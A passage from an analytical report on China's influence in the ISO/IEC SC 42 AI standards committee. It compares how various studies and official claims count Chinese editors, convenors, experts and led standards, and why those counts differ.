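CESI also used the symposium to present China's strategy for global AI governance and standards, so the participants were interested in shaping the rules as well as following them. Besides discussing SC 42, they heard a state research academy report on the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) and Alibaba report on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols. Still, if China had already shaped the main international AI standards to suit its own companies, those companies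 should have found them easier to meet.

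## How analysts have counted Chinese influence, and why the counts differ

Estimates of China's share of the work in SC 42 range from 7% to 40%, mainly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Date | China | Total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work items with a Chinese editor | August 2022 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| Re-appointments of project editors | October 2024 | 2 | 27 | 7% |
| Convenors thanked at the plenary | October 2024 | 1 | 12 | 8% |
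| Registered experts | July 2025 | 106 | More than 800 | 13% at most |
| Standards led | July 2025 | 9 | 81 | 11% |
| Convenors of the regular working groups | December 2026 | 2 | 5 | 40% |

### The 2022 study for the US government

In a defence law for 2021, the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to commission a study of China's effect on international standards for emerging technologies. The Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis (CIRA), a think tank within Exovera, did the study. Exovera is owned by an American defence contractor.

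According to Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), China was not particularly influential in SC 42, and 5 of the committee's 32 work items had Chinese editors. China's mirror committee now lists six documents as published. Five of them came out in 2022 or later, so they are probably the five work items Exovera counted.

Exovera found much more Chinese influence at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. China had 16 member organisations there in December 2012 and 106 in July 2022, when the United States had 118. The ITU divides its standards work into topics called Questions, each with a rapporteur in charge. Between 2017 and 2021, 56 of the 81 Questions had a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur.

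Exovera's explanation was that China does best where there is little competition for posts. An ITU study group can have five or more vice-chairs, and China had about one in each group. But China held only two of the 11 chairs, the same number as Korea and Japan, and one in the next period. SC 42's posts are more like the chairs, because each working group has one convenor and most projects have one editor.

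The contrast between the two organisations was just as sharp three years later. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report*, a set of slides from July 2025, credits China with leading 96 of the 100 standards in an ITU group on AI and multimedia, but only 9 of 81 in SC 42. An analyst who combines the two counts will therefore find much more Chinese influence than one who looks only at SC 42.

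Exovera also warned that ISO publishes almost nothing about who writes its standards. Even buyers of a standard do not learn its authors' names. Its researchers had to piece authorship together from media reports, working groups' lists of editors and the web pages of standards organisations. They concluded that ISO's data could not support any quantitative analysis of trends. Their count for SC 42 is therefore a snapshot from 2022 and a weak starting point for measuring China's progress since.

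This method may also explain why Exovera credits China with leading ISO/IEC 20546, while China's mirror committee does not include it in its list of Chinese-led documents. The standard, which SC 42 published in 2019, provides an overview and vocabulary of big data.

One possible explanation is that the mirror committee counts only projects that began in SC 42, which inherited its big data programme from an older working group. Another is that Exovera relied on a report that exaggerated a Chinese contributor's role. I expect the mirror committee to know which projects its own experts led, but nothing on record settles the question. Including 20546 would raise the number of published Chinese-led documents from six to seven.

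### Editors and convenors at Versailles

The evidence for October 2024 is firmer because SC 42's resolutions name editors and give their countries. At Versailles that month, the committee re-appointed editors for 27 projects. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, Korea had three, China, the United States, India and Canada had two each, and four other countries had one each.

This list is partial because it covers only re-appointments. It is also not a good guide to work in progress, because both Chinese entries were for documents published that year. The same meeting named or supported eight people as editors of new projects. Adding them gives China 3 of 35 entries, or about 9%, while India, Japan and Korea have five each.

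The numbers are so small that one more Chinese editor among the 27 would have raised China's share from 7% to 11%. The result also depends on whether analysts count projects or people, because one American edited both American projects, while China's two projects had different editors.

SC 42 also thanked 12 convenors at Versailles, including one from China, Ning Sun, and two each from Canada and Japan. The 12 included the convenors of joint groups with other committees. China had one of the five convenors of regular working groups.

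The 40% in the table also depends on the total used. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) ("Are China-led AI standards being used abroad?") attributes the figure to an official from China's market regulator. It counts two Chinese convenors among the five regular working groups. Including the six joint working groups that SC 42 had in September 2025 would reduce China's share to 2 of 11, or 18%.

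Leaving out the joint groups is arguably reasonable, since some cover narrow subjects such as finance. Even so, a convenor's powers are limited, so having 40% of the convenors does not mean having an equal share of the influence.

China was less visible in some of the minor posts. None of the 11 liaison representatives that SC 42 named at its Versailles meeting was Chinese, and the committee that drafted the resolutions had no Chinese members. This was only one meeting, but it suggests that China's gains in convenorships had not extended to every kind of post.

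### Registered experts and standards led

SESEC reported in July 2025 that SC 42 had 106 Chinese experts. According to CESI's slides from the same month, the committee also had more than 400 experts from the United States and more than 300 from the European Union.

These figures look rough, because with China's they add up to more than 800, about the total SESEC reported for the whole committee. That leaves little room for the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Korea and India, all of which supply editors.

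If CESI's figures are even approximately right, the number of experts is a poor guide to who leads projects. The United States had about four times as many experts as China but led slightly fewer projects. CESI credits the United States with 8 standards, China with 9 and the EU with 31, which is about two standards per 100 American experts, nine per 100 Chinese experts and ten per 100 EU experts.

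The newest Chinese figure, from the People's Daily Overseas Edition in December 2026, is 155 *renci*, a unit for instances rather than individuals. An expert who registered with three working groups could be counted three times, so the apparent growth of almost half in under a year and a half may not reflect the same growth in the number of people. The same article's figure of nearly 400 Chinese experts covers all AI work in ISO and IEC.

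CESI's count of standards led is closer to what most people mean by influence, but it is inconsistent about what is being counted. The figures 8, 9 and 31 appear on one slide as standards that each side led, and on another as "international proposals", a different category.

The total of 81 is also unclear, since SC 42's published documents and active projects came to 101 two months later. China's share hardly changes, however, because the eleven documents on its December 2025 list are also about 11% of 101.

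China leads 11% of projects, far more than the equal share of about 2% for each of the 48 P-members CESI counted. Its share is roughly level with that of the United States and far below that of the EU. But the EU is not a single member of SC 42, and its countries vote separately.

### The claim of 78 standards

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). That is far more than the eleven documents in SC 42 that China's mirror committee had listed a year earlier.

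Most of the gap comes from other committees. The regulator worked with 15 technical bodies on the 49 sector standards, which cover subjects such as smart cities, manufacturing, logistics and water. For example, China started an ISO committee on innovative logistics and runs its secretariat. The IEC's committee on industrial automation has published the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, the use of data to repair machines before they break down.

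The regulator also seems to define "AI standard" broadly. Its examples include published standards on managing data in water systems and on the data framework for digital models of cities. AI systems may use such data, but many people would not call these AI standards.

The 78 standards counted in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* ("China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards"; Wang, 2026) include some that are unfinished. The article uses the Chinese verb *yanzhi*, which covers research and development as well as finished work. Two of the examples that officials gave, a standard on the use of AI in running smart cities and a guide to smart warehousing, had only been approved as projects.

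"Led" may also be too strong for some of the sector standards. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* ("China leads the development of 29 foundational international AI standards"), writes that China "led" the 29 foundational standards but "coordinated and promoted" the 49 sector standards. Wang's report uses "led" for both groups.

The 29 foundational standards are the better comparison with SC 42's eleven, but that count also covers more than one committee. Wang places the 29 in ISO and IEC generally and includes human-computer interaction, which is not the main subject of any of the eleven. That work probably belongs to JTC 1's separate subcommittee for user interfaces.

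In July 2026 Chinese experts registered preliminary projects on interfaces for robots, control by eye movements and AI agents for people with impaired vision, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition. Several standards on affective computing, which deals with recognising and responding to human emotions, had reached the final draft stage. New projects in SC 42 since December 2025 may account for some of the remaining difference, but the news reports list only some of the 78, so the counts can't be reconciled exactly.

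The claim could still be accurate on its own terms. It even leaves out the ITU, where China leads many more AI standards. But it cannot show how much influence China has in SC 42, and comparing 78 with the earlier eleven would wrongly suggest a sevenfold increase.

### What the counts miss

The most important gap in these counts is that they don't show who shaped the text of the standards. A country may get a crucial definition changed through its comments without having an editor, and an editor may spend years recording other people's decisions. Because drafts and comments are not public, outsiders usually can't tell who was responsible for the wording.

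Counting can also encourage people to produce more of whatever is being counted. Exovera found forms on which Chinese standards experts report to SAC how many posts they hold, projects they lead and meetings they attend. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang district offered organisations up to 30,000 yuan for helping to write an international standard. Such rewards give organisations a reason to take part even if they have nothing useful to add.

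Exovera reported that standards experts had complained about large numbers of weak Chinese proposals. This is a good reason not to treat the number of proposals as a measure of influence in any organisation, although the complaint was not specifically about SC 42, where the new project ballot should stop some weak proposals.

A count also gives every document the same weight. According to Fu, CESI's vice president, Fan Kefeng, said that EU bodies had adopted the Chinese-led data quality standard 5259-4 as an important reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. If so, this one standard could matter more than several Technical Reports. But Fan's institute has an interest in promoting the standard, and Fu does not identify the EU bodies.

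Even Chinese experts can disagree about how useful a document is. Jia Yijun of CESI told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that Chinese companies could directly use TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, in developing and testing their products. A year earlier, an Alibaba Cloud expert had told the mirror committee that the document's technical details were unlikely to apply directly in China.

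Assigning nationality is also a problem. The ITU assigns companies to the country where they are headquartered, but it treats Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary based in the United States, as American. Counting SC 42 posts by employer would have moved Diab's post to China while Diab worked for Huawei, but it would also have moved some German, Irish and Canadian posts to the United States.

### How worried should other countries be?

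In *China's approach to AI standardisation*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu (2024) calls AI standards "a major battleground" on which states compete for the power to set rules. On this view, even modest gains matter because early standards can affect technologies for years.

Exovera raised a more specific concern, that China had sometimes gained influence by steering the basic documents that later work builds on, such as overviews, terminologies and reference architectures. Of the six published Chinese-led documents in SC 42, two are overviews and one is a reference architecture. But these three cover fairly narrow subjects, and the committee's main terminology standard had a German editor.

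Nora von Ingersleben-Seip found in 2023 that American and Chinese experts readily collaborate on technical AI standards, which also seems at odds with the idea of a battleground. If they do, a Chinese editorship is not automatically a loss for the United States, because Americans can help write the document. The finding is less reassuring for standards on ethics or safety, where the disagreements may be about values.

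Analysts also disagree about whose interests Chinese experts represent. Exovera describes China's approach as fundamentally led by the state, while Zhu calls it "state-guided but enterprise-led". Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin's *Strategic technology competition revisited* explains the strategy through China's national innovation system, the network of institutions that develops and spreads new technology. If companies mostly lead, a Huawei expert may be pursuing Huawei's commercial interests rather than a government plan. The two will often overlap, because the government supports Chinese companies' work on standards.

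The case against concern about Chinese influence rests mainly on SC 42's rules. Exovera reported that the vast majority of industry experts and others involved in standards work thought ISO and IEC had strong enough safeguards to stop any one country from dominating. It concluded that anxiety about China's growing membership and leadership in some standards bodies "may be overblown".

These people know the process well, but they also have reasons to defend the institutions they work in. The rules make it hard to force a text through, but they do less to limit the advantage of proposing a project and writing its first draft. China has also gained more projects and a second convenorship since the study. Exovera itself recommended carefully monitoring the ISO, IEC and JTC 1 committees on emerging technologies.

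It also recommended that the United States make extra funding for standards organisations depend on their publishing information about authors and how widely the standards are used. That would make it much easier to check who led each project and to give more weight to the documents that companies use. Analysts would still need the drafts and comments to see whose arguments changed a text.
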